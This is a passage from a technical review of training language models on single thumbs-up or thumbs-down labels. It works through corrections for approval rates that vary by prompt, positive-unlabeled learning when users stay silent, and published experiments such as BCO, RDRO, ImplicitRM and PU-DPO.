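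Gong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, also pool single results from different prompts. Their estimates of a model's success rates had a 69% lower squared error than a simple average over the batch. However, the pooling contributes less to this than it may seem. For 0/1 rewards $R_j$ and initial estimates $\hat V_j$, their formula simplifies to

$$\tilde V_i = \hat V_i \times \frac{\sum_{j \ne i} R_j/(1-\hat V_j)}{\sum_{j \ne i} \hat V_j/(1-\hat V_j)}.$$

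The fraction is nearly the same for every prompt, so the batch mostly shows how far to scale all the initial estimates up or down. The differences between prompts come from the initial estimates. Gong and colleagues get these estimates by sampling several answers to each question in advance and checking them automatically, which isn't possible with a log that has only one thumbs-up or thumbs-down per prompt.

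These methods come from reinforcement learning, where the policy changes during training. *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling* (2026) warns that separate estimates for each prompt may lag behind the policy. This is less of a problem for a fixed log, because π(x) describes the reference policy, which stays the same throughout the run. The developer needs new estimates only when a new model becomes the reference.

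The estimate of a prompt's approval rate should not use that prompt's own label. *ThinkPrior* (2026) represents each success rate by a Beta distribution, whose mean is the estimate and whose *pseudo-count* expresses certainty as an equivalent number of past labels. Suppose similar prompts suggest a rate of 0.2 with a pseudo-count of 8. Adding a thumbs-up on the prompt itself raises the estimate to 2.6/9, or 0.29, and lowers the weight 1/π(x) on that thumbs-up from 5 to about 3.5, so every thumbs-up on such prompts would lose about 30% of its proper weight. To prevent this, the developer can split the log into parts and estimate the rates in each part with a classifier trained on the others.

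### Adding the user

If a lenient user approves of 90% of responses and a strict user approves of 30% of the same responses, the lenient user supplies three quarters of the thumbs-ups. A classifier that also receives the user's past approval rate can estimate $\pi(x,u)$, the approval rate for prompt $x$ and user $u$. Using this estimate to weight the feedback gives the two users equal influence.

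Most users leave few ratings, so their past rates need a pseudo-count too. With an overall rate of 0.6 and a pseudo-count of 10, a user with three ratings, all thumbs-down, gets an estimate of 0.46 instead of 0. A user's past rate also depends on both their leniency and the kinds of prompts they write. A user who asks only about obscure bugs will look strict unless the classifier takes the prompts into account, and even then it can separate strictness from the effect of the prompts only if other people ask similar questions.

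Ma and colleagues estimate a separate coefficient for each user, also written α, from embeddings of the user's past writing. It measures how much other people's writing resembles the user's, so a developer can't use it as an approval rate.

### How BCO matches the two sets

BCO weights each thumbs-down by an estimate of its prompt's odds of a thumbs-up, $p(+ \mid x)/p(- \mid x)$. Jung and colleagues compute this estimate by first passing the prompt through a small, frozen text-embedding model with 137 million parameters. Eight logistic regressions, each trained on a different split of the data, then use the embedding to predict whether the prompt comes from the thumbs-up set.

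Multiplying a prompt's share of the thumbs-downs by these odds gives

$$p(x \mid -)\,\frac{\pi(x)}{1-\pi(x)} = \frac{p(x)\,\pi(x)}{1-\alpha} = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\;p(x \mid +).$$

The weighted thumbs-downs have the same mix of prompts as the thumbs-ups, which removes the difference in difficulty between the two sets. The factor α/(1 − α) appears because Jung and colleagues' derivation assumes equal numbers of thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs. When α is 0.39, this factor makes the total weight of the thumbs-downs 36% too small. Multiplying the weights by (1 − α)/α would fix this.

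The shared mix is that of the thumbs-up set, in which a prompt has π(x)/α times its share of the log. If a log has equal numbers of labels on the poem and bug prompts, with approval rates of 0.8 and 0.2, BCO trains as if four fifths of the prompts were poems. A prompt with an approval rate of 1% would keep only a fiftieth of its share. This matters because the model can't learn each prompt's policy separately. Prompts share parameters, so when a change would help poems and hurt bug fixes, the poems have four times the influence, even though the developer may well have wanted better bug fixes most of all.

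Jung and colleagues also tried leaving the thumbs-downs unweighted and weighting the thumbs-ups by the inverse odds. Both sets then have the thumbs-down mix of prompts, in which the bug prompt supplies 80% of the examples. In another variant, they weighted by the entropy of the predicted label, which is highest at an approval rate of 0.5. Entropy is the same at 0.2 as at 0.8, so this variant doesn't correct the imbalance between the poem and bug prompts.

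### A full correction for RDRO

Nobody seems to have published an implementation of the prompt-dependent α(x) that Takahashi and colleagues propose. The 2026 methods described above estimate success rates to choose questions or reduce noise in reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues come closer by estimating preference separately for each example, but they use those estimates to train reward models.

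On a raw log, changing α alone made the errors worse in the two-prompt example. There, users approve of responses A and B to the hard prompt 30% and 10% of the time, and the pooled rate is 0.5. If the loss uses the hard prompt's own rate of 0.2 but the examples keep their original weights, the contribution of a response with approval probability $a$ is

$$\frac{a}{0.5}\bigl[1.2\log(1+r) - \log r\bigr] + \frac{1-a}{0.5}\,0.8\log(1+r).$$

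The best ratio $r = p_\theta/p_{\text{ref}}$ is 0.484 for A and 0.135 for B. The reference policy gives each response half the time, so their probabilities would add up to about 0.31. With the pooled rate in the loss they add up to 0.4, so the correct rate makes the total fall even further short of 1. This happens because the hard prompt still has too few thumbs-ups and too many thumbs-downs relative to its share of the log, and the new loss depends on both shares being right.

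The full correction therefore has two parts:

1. Weight each thumbs-up by α/π(x) and each thumbs-down by (1 − α)/(1 − π(x)).
2. Replace α in the loss with π(x).

The weights cancel the factors by which the two sets over- or underrepresent a prompt, so both sets now have the prompt mix of the whole log. A response then contributes

$$\frac{a}{\pi}\bigl[(1+\pi)\log(1+r) - \log r\bigr] + \frac{1-a}{1-\pi}(1-\pi)\log(1+r) = \Bigl(1+\frac{a}{\pi}\Bigr)\log(1+r) - \frac{a}{\pi}\log r,$$

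where π stands for π(x). The minimum is at $r = a/\pi(x)$, which is exactly $p^+/p_{\text{ref}}$. These ratios give probabilities that add up to 1 on every prompt, so the constraint no longer distorts anything. On the hard prompt, A gets its correct probability of 75%.

The factor 1 − π(x) cancels for the thumbs-downs, and α drops out when we write the loss as an average over the whole log:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{log}}\Bigl[\log(1+r_\theta) + \frac{\ell}{\pi(x)}\log\bigl(1+1/r_\theta\bigr)\Bigr].$$

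Every logged response pays the first term, whatever its label. A thumbs-up adds the second, divided by the prompt's approval rate. A developer therefore needs only one extra number for each thumbs-up and none for the thumbs-downs. (The same two changes also correct DDRO's loss, but there the weights on the thumbs-downs don't cancel.)

The estimates don't have to be exact. With an estimate $\hat\pi$ in place of π(x), the best ratios on a prompt give a total probability of π(x)/$\hat\pi$. If the estimate for the hard prompt is 0.25 instead of 0.2, the total is 0.8 and A gets 77%. If it is 0.15, the total is 1.33 and A gets 73%. Both are much closer to the correct 75% than the 86% from the uncorrected loss.

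This simple form fails when users click selectively, because the weights and the loss then need different rates. The weights correct the make-up of the labelled sets, so they should use the share of thumbs-ups among the labels. The loss should use the share of the reference policy's responses that users approve of. If users approve of 80% of bug fixes but give equal numbers of thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs, the weights should use 0.5 and the loss should use 0.8. A classifier trained on the labels estimates only the first rate.

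### The cost at very low rates

The weight 1/π(x) becomes very large when approval is rare. The quantity $\ell/\pi(x)$ always averages 1, but its variance is (1 − π(x))/π(x), which is 0.25 at an approval rate of 0.8 and 99 at a rate of 0.01. The table shows how many labels a group of similar prompts needs for the average of $\ell/\pi(x)$ to have a standard error of 10%.

| Approval rate | Weight on a thumbs-up, 1/π | Labels needed | Expected thumbs-ups among them |
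|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 25 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 400 | 80 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 9,900 | 99 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 99,900 | about 100 |

At low rates, the requirement is about a hundred thumbs-ups, regardless of the number of thumbs-downs. The correction can't make up for information missing from the log. It can also bring back the unstable training that RDRO was meant to prevent. At the first step, a thumbs-up pushes on its response with a strength of (1 − π)/(2π), and a thumbs-down with a strength of 1/2. At a rate of 0.001, one thumbs-up is about a thousand times as strong as a thumbs-down and could dominate a batch of 128 examples.

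Small errors in the estimate also matter more at low rates. Estimating 0.51 instead of 0.5 changes the weight by 2%, but estimating 0.02 instead of 0.01 halves it. BCO has this weakness at high rates instead. It gives tiny weights to thumbs-downs on hard prompts, but at an approval rate of 0.99 it gives each thumbs-down a weight of 99.

Developers often limit such weights. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) restricts similar weights to between 0.8 and 1.25 and rescales them to average 1 in its experiments on correcting biased AI judges. Limits that tight would undo most of the correction here. In the two-prompt log, the weights α/π(x) on the thumbs-ups are 0.625 and 2.5. Clipping them to 0.8 and 1.25 gives the hard prompt 28% of the weighted thumbs-ups, when it should have 50% and has 20% without correction.

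A looser limit, such as treating every rate below 0.05 as 0.05, keeps all weights at 20 or less and doesn't affect most prompts. But on a prompt with a true rate of 0.01, the best ratios would then add to a total probability of only 0.2, and training would have to put the remaining 0.8 somewhere. Leaving out prompts with very low estimated rates may be safer. The choice should depend only on the estimated rate, not the label, because keeping the rare thumbs-ups and discarding the thumbs-downs would make these prompts look easy.

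## When silence is not a thumbs-down: positive-unlabeled learning

A classifier trained only on rated responses leaves out most of a log, because most users press nothing. Some logs record only approval, because users can give a heart, copy the answer or share it, but have no button to show disapproval. A developer could count silence as disapproval, as Meta's Love-reaction reward model does, but this labels a poem as disliked when a user enjoys it and closes the window without reacting.

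*Positive-unlabeled (PU) learning* trains a classifier from examples known to be positive and examples whose label is unknown. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (Bekker, Robberechts and Davis, 2018) gives the example of medical records, which list only diagnosed diseases. A patient without a diagnosis may be healthy or may never have seen a doctor.

### Subtracting the hidden approvals

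Suppose users approve of 600 of the 1,000 responses in a log, but only a few users leave a heart. If a developer trains a classifier with all 1,000 responses marked as disapproved, 600 of the penalties are mistakes, and the developer doesn't know which. But if the responses with hearts are typical of everything users liked, their average penalty is a good estimate of the average for all 600. The developer can then subtract 600 times that amount from the total penalty.

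To write this as a formula, let $f(x,y)$ be the classifier's predicted probability of approval, and let $\bar\pi$ be the *class prior*, the share of all responses that users approve of, whether or not they react. The log as a whole is a mixture of approved responses, with weight $\bar\pi$, and disapproved ones, with weight $1-\bar\pi$. The average penalty on disapproved responses therefore satisfies

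$$(1-\bar\pi)\,\mathbb{E}_{-}\bigl[-\log(1-f)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{log}}\bigl[-\log(1-f)\bigr] - \bar\pi\,\mathbb{E}_{+}\bigl[-\log(1-f)\bigr],$$

and the total loss, or *risk*, is this amount plus $\bar\pi\,\mathbb{E}_{+}[-\log f]$. The hearts supply both averages over approved responses, so the formula needs no disapproved examples. DDRO rearranges the mixture identity in the same way, with the reference policy in place of the unlabeled log.

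Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, cite a theoretical result that unlabeled data can be better than real negatives. Under some conditions, PU learning has the tighter error bound when

$$\frac{\bar\pi}{\sqrt{n_+}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n_u}} < \frac{1-\bar\pi}{\sqrt{n_-}},$$

where $n_+$, $n_u$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of positive, unlabeled and negative examples. With a prior of 0.6, 10,000 hearts and 625,000 responses in all, the hearts and the silence give a tighter bound than the hearts and up to about 3,000 thumbs-downs.

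The subtraction causes trouble with large networks, however. A flexible network can memorise the responses with hearts and predict approval for them with near certainty. The subtracted penalty then becomes enormous, and the estimated risk falls below zero, although a real average of penalties never could. Kiryo and colleagues replace the estimated loss on disapproved responses with zero whenever it is negative:

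$$\bar\pi\,\mathbb{E}_{+}[-\log f] + \max\Bigl\{0,\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{log}}[-\log(1-f)] - \bar\pi\,\mathbb{E}_{+}[-\log(1-f)]\Bigr\}.$$

In one test, they trained a network to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, using 100 labeled even digits and 59,900 unlabeled images. They used a bounded loss instead of the logarithm. With the original formula, the training risk went negative and the network did badly on new digits. The non-negative version had the lowest test risk of the methods compared, including one that trained on 100 even and 50 odd labeled digits.

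### One constant again

The class prior is a single number for the whole log, but approval can still vary by prompt here, because the mixture formula holds for the log as a whole regardless of that variation. Unlike a policy, a standalone classifier can also give every bug fix a low score and every poem a high one.

The number does have to be right. If the developer uses ρ instead of $\bar\pi$, the risk is lowest when

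$$f(x,y) = a(x,y)\,\frac{\rho}{\bar\pi}.$$

If the true prior is 0.6 and the assumed prior is 0.3, every estimate is half what it should be. If the assumed prior is 0.75 instead, a response that 80% of users like gets a score of 1, and so does any better response. Responses that score below 1 are still ranked correctly.

Kiryo and colleagues tested the non-negative version with priors from 0.8 to 1.2 times the true value. Underestimating the prior hurt performance more than overestimating it, and on a set of small photographs the best result came from a prior 1.2 times the true value. They suggest that a larger prior also limits overfitting. The constant therefore serves two purposes, as α does in RDRO.

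### Which approvals get a label

The formula relies on the assumption that the responses with hearts are a fair sample of all approved responses. In PU learning this assumption is called *selected completely at random*, meaning that every positive example has the same chance of being labeled. Bekker and colleagues point out that it often fails. For instance, whether a sick patient has been diagnosed depends on how severe the symptoms are and on the patient's social and economic position.

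In a feedback log, the chance that an approving user reacts is the feedback propensity, $e(x,y)$. Its average over approved responses is $\bar e$. If the propensity varies, the classifier with the correct prior learns

$$f(x,y) = a(x,y)\,\frac{e(x,y)}{\bar e}.$$

Suppose a log has equal numbers of poems and bug fixes, and people who like a bug fix are twice as likely to leave a heart as people who like a poem.

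| | Poems | Bug fixes |
|---|---|---|
| True approval rate | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Feedback propensity | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Responses with a heart | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Estimated approval, silence counted as disapproval | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| Estimated approval, PU learning with the correct prior of 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Estimated approval, PU learning with the correct propensities | 0.8 | 0.4 |

PU learning with the correct class prior gets the average approval rate right, but because it assumes a constant propensity, it again gives poems and bug fixes the same approval rate. A bug fix that 80% of users like would need a score of 1.2, which is impossible, so the unclipped risk can fall without limit as the bug fix's score approaches 1. The non-negative version only partly prevents this, because its floor applies to the average over all prompts. The bug fixes can still contribute a negative amount as long as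 the poems offset it.

*Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) relaxes the assumption by letting the propensity depend on some of an example's features. If the developer knows the propensities, each heart on a response with propensity $e$ stands for $1/e$ approvals. The classifier is therefore trained on that response with a weight of $1/e$ as approved and $1 - 1/e$, which is negative, as disapproved. With a propensity of 0.02, the weights are 50 and −49. The −49 cancels the 49 silent approvals that the log wrongly counts as disapproval.

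Bekker and colleagues prove that this weighting is unbiased when the propensities are exact. When they aren't, the bias on an approved response is proportional to $1 - e/\hat e$, where $\hat e$ is the estimate. Guessing half the true propensity gives a factor of −1, and guessing double gives 0.5, so underestimating causes more bias than overestimating by the same factor.

The weights also make the estimates noisy. With a known propensity of 0.02, it takes about 98,000 responses from the poem log to estimate an approval rate of 0.8 with a standard error of two percentage points. If every user gave an opinion, 400 would be enough.

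*Quantifying and Auditing LLM Evaluation via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) lists a 2019 paper by Kato and colleagues among methods that let selection depend on the example. Bekker and colleagues describe a related approach in which positives that look like negatives are less likely to get a label. This seems plausible for hearts, which people may save for the answers they like best. If the propensity rises with the approval probability, so does the share of responses with a heart. Ranking responses by that share then puts them in the right order, although the shares exaggerate the differences between them.

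### Approval or propensity?

We can't tell from the log in the table that its two topics differ. An approval rate of 0.8 with a propensity of 0.02 gives hearts on 1.6% of responses, and so does a rate of 0.4 with a propensity of 0.04. A rate of 1 with a propensity of 0.016 fits equally well. More data of the same kind would only make the estimate of 1.6% more precise.

The most direct solution is for the developer to ask a random sample of users for their opinions. If 400 users answered on each topic, the estimates would have standard errors of 0.02 to 0.025, far less than the gap between 0.8 and 0.4. Nearly everyone asked would have to answer, or the survey would have the same problem.

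A thumbs-down button also helps if satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to give feedback. The poems would then have thumbs-downs on 0.4% of responses and the bug fixes on 2.4%. If dissatisfied users are more likely to give feedback, by an unknown factor that differs between topics, the thumbs-downs don't settle the question either.

Making the heart button bigger for a random half of users isn't enough to determine the propensity. If hearts on poems double from 1.6% to 3.2%, the propensity has doubled, but it could have gone from 0.02 to 0.04 or from 0.04 to 0.08.

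Bekker and colleagues make two assumptions instead. The first is that the propensity depends on fewer features than approval does, such as the topic alone, so that it is constant within each topic. The second is that something fixes its level, such as some responses that everyone approves of. If everyone approves of the best poems and the best bug fixes, and these get hearts 2% and 4% of the time, those are the propensities. Dividing a 1.6% rate of hearts by them gives approval rates of 0.8 for poems and 0.4 for bug fixes. But if only half of users approve of the best bug fixes, this method estimates the propensity for bug fixes at half its true value and their approval rate at double.

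Bekker and colleagues tested the approach on eight datasets by adding artificial features that determined the propensity, which ranged from 0.2 to 0.8. A method that learned both approval and propensity did significantly better than methods that assumed a constant propensity. Sometimes even treating unlabeled examples as negative beat the constant-propensity methods. They call the learned propensities very accurate because the mean squared error was below 0.1 on all but one dataset. Guessing 0.5 every time would also meet that threshold, since its error could never exceed 0.09, but they also report that many of the errors were close to zero. The method was given the features that determined the propensity, and the propensities were at least ten times those in the poem log.

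Training a language model doesn't always require separating the two. If the propensity depends only on the prompt, it cancels when we compare responses to that prompt:

$$p(y \mid x, \text{heart}) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,a(x,y)\,e(x)}{\pi(x)\,e(x)} = p^+(y \mid x).$$

Simply imitating the responses with hearts therefore still has the right target on every prompt, although prompts with a high propensity supply more of the examples. This fails when the response itself affects the propensity, as it would if people were more likely to leave a heart after a friendly goodbye.

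### Priors that differ between groups

A developer who trains a separate classifier for each topic needs a class prior for each topic. Separate priors are also needed for the training log and the prompts on which the classifier will run, if the priors differ between them. Several PU methods handle differing priors, mostly by assuming label shift, which means that approved responses have the same distribution of features in every group.

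*Positive-Unlabeled Classification under Class Prior Shift and Asymmetric Error* (Charoenphakdee and Sugiyama, 2018) shows that, if the new prior is known, a shift in the prior is equivalent to a change in the relative penalties for the two kinds of error. For example, when the prior falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the classifier should predict approval only if the probability of approval it estimated under the old prior is above 0.8. The threshold would be the same if the prior were still 0.5 but wrongly predicting approval were penalized four times as heavily as wrongly predicting disapproval.

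In *Positive-Unlabeled Classification under Class-Prior Shift*, Nakajima and Sugiyama (2021) estimate a density ratio during training and use the class priors only when classifying. This would suit a log with many topics, because the developer could revise one topic's prior without retraining.

The new prior may be unknown. *Prior shift estimation for positive unlabeled data* (2025) estimates it from positive and unlabeled examples in the old group and only unlabeled examples in the new one. In its illustration, the share of positives rises from 0.2 to 0.8. A developer could in principle use this method to estimate approval on a new topic without any hearts on that topic. But the label-shift assumption is as doubtful here as it was for rated responses.

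*A Unified Positive-Unlabeled Learning Framework for Document-Level Relation Extraction* (2022) gives each class of relation between entities in a text its own prior. It also corrects for a smaller shift, which occurs when the unlabeled set leaves out the labelled examples. If a share $\pi_\ell$ of all examples are labelled positives, the share of positives among the rest is

$$\frac{\pi - \pi_\ell}{1 - \pi_\ell}.$$

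For the poems, this lowers the prior only from 0.8 to 0.797. If half of all responses had a heart, it would be 0.6.

Many methods for language models still use one constant for all prompts. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) adds unpaired responses to a small set of labelled pairs. It fixes one prior for the share of good responses in the unpaired data and uses one reward threshold at a time to label responses to every prompt. With 1% of the UltraFeedback dataset, the method beat strong baselines that had 10%, so a shared constant can still give useful results. Zhang and colleagues look for an AI judge's verdicts that people would agree with. Their guarantee requires the developer to choose a fraction of the verdicts no larger than the fraction people would actually agree with, which is again one unknown number.

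### ImplicitRM and its four groups

Wang and colleagues try to learn approval and propensity together. Their example is similar to the poem and bug log. People copy a good answer to a factual question into their notes, but they rarely copy a reply in casual conversation, however much they like it. Their method, ImplicitRM, sorts responses into four hidden groups by whether the user approved and was inclined to act. The log shows an action only when both are true, so the other three groups look the same in it.

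Two small networks on top of a frozen language model predict approval and propensity. Training alternates between two steps:

1. Use the current predictions to work out how likely each silent response is to belong to each of the three silent groups.
2. Treat those probabilities as labels and update both networks.

Consider a poem with a predicted 0.8 chance that the user approves of it and a predicted 0.02 chance that the user is inclined to act on approval. If the poem gets no feedback, there is a 79.7% chance that the user approved but wasn't inclined to act, a 19.9% chance that the user disapproved and wasn't inclined to act, and a 0.4% chance that the user disapproved but would have acted on a better poem.

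Wang and colleagues prove that the loss is unbiased if these group probabilities are correct. But the probabilities come from the predictions that the method is trying to learn. If hearts appear on 1.6% of poems and the current predictions are 0.8 and 0.02, the new average label for approval is

$$0.016 + 0.984 \times \frac{0.8 \times 0.98}{0.984} = 0.8,$$

so the prediction stays where it is. Starting from 0.4 and 0.04, the same calculation gives 0.4. If both predictions start at 0.5 and nothing else constrains them, they move together and settle at about 0.126, whose square is 0.016. Each answer fits the log perfectly, and the starting point decides between them.

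Bekker and colleagues use the same update for approval, but they let the propensity depend on only a few chosen features. ImplicitRM gives both networks the same embedding of the prompt and response. The networks may still converge to a sensible solution because they are small and tend to generalise smoothly, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Bekker and colleagues also advise retraining the classifier with propensity weights when positives and negatives overlap, as they surely do when 80% of users like a response and 20% don't.

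Wang and colleagues tested ImplicitRM on three public datasets by hiding some of the known positive labels. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the true labels that the predictions explain.

| | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence counted as disapproval | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 |
| Non-negative PU learning | 0.279 | 0.467 | 0.647 |
| ImplicitRM with the propensity network frozen | 0.219 | 0.395 | 0.646 |
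| ImplicitRM without hidden approvals | 0.244 | 0.446 | 0.685 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.311 | 0.521 | 0.787 |

The researchers also used the reward models to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, its safety score was 0.926 when trained with ImplicitRM, 0.906 with the best competing method, and 0.838 with the reward model that counted silence as disapproval.

These results are good evidence against treating silence as disapproval. They are much weaker evidence that ImplicitRM can separate approval from propensity, because in the simulation the chance of acting depended only on whether the true label was positive. An approved answer to a factual question was as likely to keep its label as an approved reply in casual conversation, so the experiment left out the variation that motivated the method. Freezing the propensity network lowered the scores, which Wang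 and colleagues take as a sign that propensities vary between responses. Since approved responses all had the same propensity, I suspect the scores fell because the frozen network had the wrong overall level of propensity.

The researchers also varied the share of approved responses that kept their labels from 10% to 90%. On UltraFeedback, ImplicitRM's R² was about 0.65 higher than that of counting silence as disapproval when 10% kept their labels, and about 0.10 higher when 90% did. Real reaction rates can be far below 10%. At those rates, correcting for silence matters most, but the log contains the least information about approval.

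### Other people's writing as unlabeled data

Ma and colleagues use PU learning to make a language model write like a particular person. Their method, C-BPO, treats the person's own past writing as approved and other people's writing as unlabeled, because much of what others write would suit this person too. Competent headlines have a lot in common, whoever wrote them, so a model that learns to avoid everything other people write will also unlearn how to write headlines.

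The loss takes BCO's classifier loss and subtracts the overlap:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{own}}[\ell_+] + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\max\Bigl\{0,\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{others}}[\ell_-] - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{own}}[\ell_-]\Bigr\},$$

where $\ell_+$ and $\ell_-$ are the losses for treating a text as approved and as disapproved. Here α is the personal coefficient mentioned earlier, the share of other people's writing that could pass for this person's. It is the same for all of the person's prompts.

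To estimate α, Ma and colleagues train a classifier to tell the person's texts from other people's. They divide its average score on other people's texts by its average score on the person's texts that were held out of training. For example, averages of 0.3 and 0.6 give an α of 0.5. The estimate is sound if the classifier can separate the texts that wouldn't suit the person from those that would. If it can't tell the person's texts from other people's at all, both sets get the same average score, so α comes out as 1 and the weight 1/(1 − α) becomes infinite.

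The correction helped on all five writing tasks in the main experiment. On each task, C-BPO scored higher than ordinary fine-tuning on the person's writing, while KTO and BCO scored lower. The metric was ROUGE-1, which counts words shared with the person's real text. On headlines, the scores were 0.191 for KTO, 0.197 for BCO, 0.203 for fine-tuning and 0.215 for C-BPO.

The best α was higher when the other writers resembled the person and lower when they didn't. Overlap could plausibly also vary between one person's prompts. A scientist may write titles like everyone else's for routine studies and unusual ones for the rest. A single α would then subtract too little from the routine titles and too much from the others. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the method is sensitive to α and that better ways to estimate it are needed.

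### Findings missing from X-ray reports

A medical application comes closer to giving each kind of prompt its own rate. In *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation*, Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) train models to write radiology reports, using past reports that often leave out findings visible in the image. They asked two radiologists to look at the images again and counted a finding as present if either saw it.

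| | Present but not reported | Present, among reports that don't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) | 11.3% | 19.8% |
| Atelectasis (partly collapsed lung) | 38.2% | 9.9% |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 43.8% | 7.2% |

The first column is one minus the propensity, and the second is the share of hidden positives in the unlabeled set. The columns rank the two findings in opposite orders because effusions were much more common in the sample. Doctors rarely left out an effusion, but an unmentioned effusion was still more likely to be present than an unmentioned enlarged heart.

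PU-DPO edits a model's draft into two versions, one that mentions a finding and one that omits it. Ordinary DPO would train the model to prefer the omission whenever the original report didn't mention the finding. PU-DPO instead applies the PU risk formula to the DPO loss, with a separate prior for each of seven findings, such as a small left-sided effusion. Each training batch covers only one finding, so one prior is correct for the whole batch. A chatbot developer could do the same with topics, given a reasonable estimate of each topic's approval rate.

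The researchers removed up to 30% of the positive mentions at random and supplied the true prior. At 30% removal, PU-DPO still detected 76% to 77% of real findings, while ordinary DPO detected steadily fewer as the removal rate rose. On real reports, PU-DPO also recovered more omitted findings overall, though the test set of 500 images was too small to be sure that the improvement was consistent.

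It didn't help with cardiomegaly. A statistical test showed that reported and unreported cases looked different, so the reported ones weren't a random sample even within that one finding. A separate prior for each group can't correct for this. Kobayashi and colleagues also found that setting the prior somewhat too low was safer than setting it too high, whereas Kiryo and colleagues had found that low priors did more damage. The two groups weighed errors differently. A low prior makes a model miss more real findings but invent fewer, which a radiologist may well prefer, but Kiryo and colleagues counted both kinds of error equally.

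## What experiments show about the size of the effect

Only one of the published experiments covered here varies the share of thumbs-ups across prompts by design and then corrects for the difference. Others use data in which approval probably varies by prompt, or skew the labels by the same amount on every prompt, so they are weaker evidence about the constant-rate assumption than their scores might suggest.

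### Thumbs-ups from one task, thumbs-downs from another

In the 2024 version of their BCO paper, Jung and colleagues built datasets from two tasks and varied the share of prompts that had both a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down. The remaining prompts had only thumbs-ups if they came from one task and only thumbs-downs if they came from the other. When the share is 1, every prompt has one label of each kind, as in split pairs. When it is 0, the label depends only on which task the prompt came from.

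When a quarter of the prompts had both thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels, KTO and BCO without matching did worse than the starting model on the task that the thumbs-downs came from. BCO with matching, which weights each thumbs-down by its prompt's estimated odds of a thumbs-up, did better than the starting model on that task. So the bias can make a model worse at a task than it was before training, and reweighting can prevent this.

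The researchers controlled which task received which label, so the cause is fairly clear. The test is weaker evidence of how large the effect would be in a real log. If the two tasks supply equal numbers of prompts, and each remaining prompt has a single label, a share of 0.25 gives one task 100 thumbs-ups for every 25 thumbs-downs and the other task the reverse. Thumbs-ups then make up 0.8 of one task's labels and 0.2 of the other's, so the odds differ by a factor of 16. In the ChatGPT figures, the odds of a good interaction differed by a factor of only 3.5 between self-expression and technical help. Differences between individual prompts may be much larger, but nobody has measured them in those logs.

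Jung and colleagues also trained on logs simulated from gpt-3.5-turbo's answers, like the one described earlier. These logs are more realistic, although the feedback still came from GPT-4's scores rather than from users.

In an ablation, which compares versions of a method with parts removed, the win rate rose from 12.18% to 16.16%, a relative gain of about a third. The paper is inconsistent about where this gain comes from. Its table shows the win rate rising from 14.60% to 16.16% when several classifiers estimate the odds instead of one, but its text gives 21.59% and 25.09% for the same step. The version that Jung and colleagues published in 2025 doesn't resolve this, because it leaves out both the matching and its tests. I trust the direction of the result more than its size.

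### What replaced the matching tests

The 2025 version instead tests BCO on HelpSteer2, which has two responses to each prompt, each scored for helpfulness. Jung and colleagues counted the top score, 4, as a thumbs-up and anything lower as a thumbs-down. With GPT-4o as the judge, BCO beat DPO on all four base models, while KTO beat DPO only on the smaller ones.

Approval rates vary somewhat between prompts in this dataset. The researchers dropped pairs with equal scores, so no prompt can have two thumbs-ups. Of the 14,442 responses, 38.65%, or about 5,580, have a thumbs-up. Each of these must belong to a different prompt, which has one thumbs-up and one thumbs-down. The other 1,640 or so prompts, 23% of the total, have two thumbs-downs. BCO can therefore do well without matching when the share of thumbs-ups is one half on most prompts and zero on the rest, but a log in which the share differs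 between whole topics is a harder case.

The comparison with KTO is less reliable. The paper's appendix lists a KTO weight of 1.58 on thumbs-downs, which were already the more common label. Unless this is a mistake and the weight was on thumbs-ups, KTO raised a response's probability only when its probability of approval was above 0.61, rather than above 0.39. BCO, in contrast, was trained on extra copies of the thumbs-ups.

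The experiments on ordinary pairs show that a shared reference point matters. With the shift δ fixed at zero, the classifier loss generally produced weaker models than DPO. With BCO's single moving δ, the results were mostly comparable to DPO's. KTO's reference point fell to zero early in training on Capybara, a set of conversations, so from then on KTO compared every response with zero. But every prompt in these datasets had one approved and one disapproved response, so a single constant suits them better than it suits a log, where approval rates vary by prompt.

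Jung and colleagues name the lack of real-world benchmarks with binary labels as the main limitation of their work.

### One label per prompt or both

Takahashi and colleagues compared KTO, DDRO and RDRO on two datasets. UF-G has one label per prompt, and 39% of its labels are thumbs-ups. It seems to be built like the simulated log of gpt-3.5-turbo's answers, in which some prompt sources had a much smaller share of thumbs-ups than others. MIX-14K splits pairs into single examples, so each prompt has both labels. DDRO and RDRO used the pooled rate of thumbs-ups, which was 0.39 on UF-G and 0.5 on MIX-14K.

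The table gives win rates in percent on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. The benchmark corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. Each figure is an average over three training runs.

| | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 3B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UF-G: KTO | 5.2 | 7.9 | 9.9 | 9.3 |
| UF-G: DDRO | 5.4 | 7.9 | 12.1 | 15.7 |
| UF-G: RDRO | 5.6 | 8.9 | 12.6 | 17.3 |
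| MIX-14K: KTO | 5.3 | 8.2 | 12.8 | 13.9 |
| MIX-14K: DDRO | 5.2 | 8.5 | 12.5 | 17.3 |
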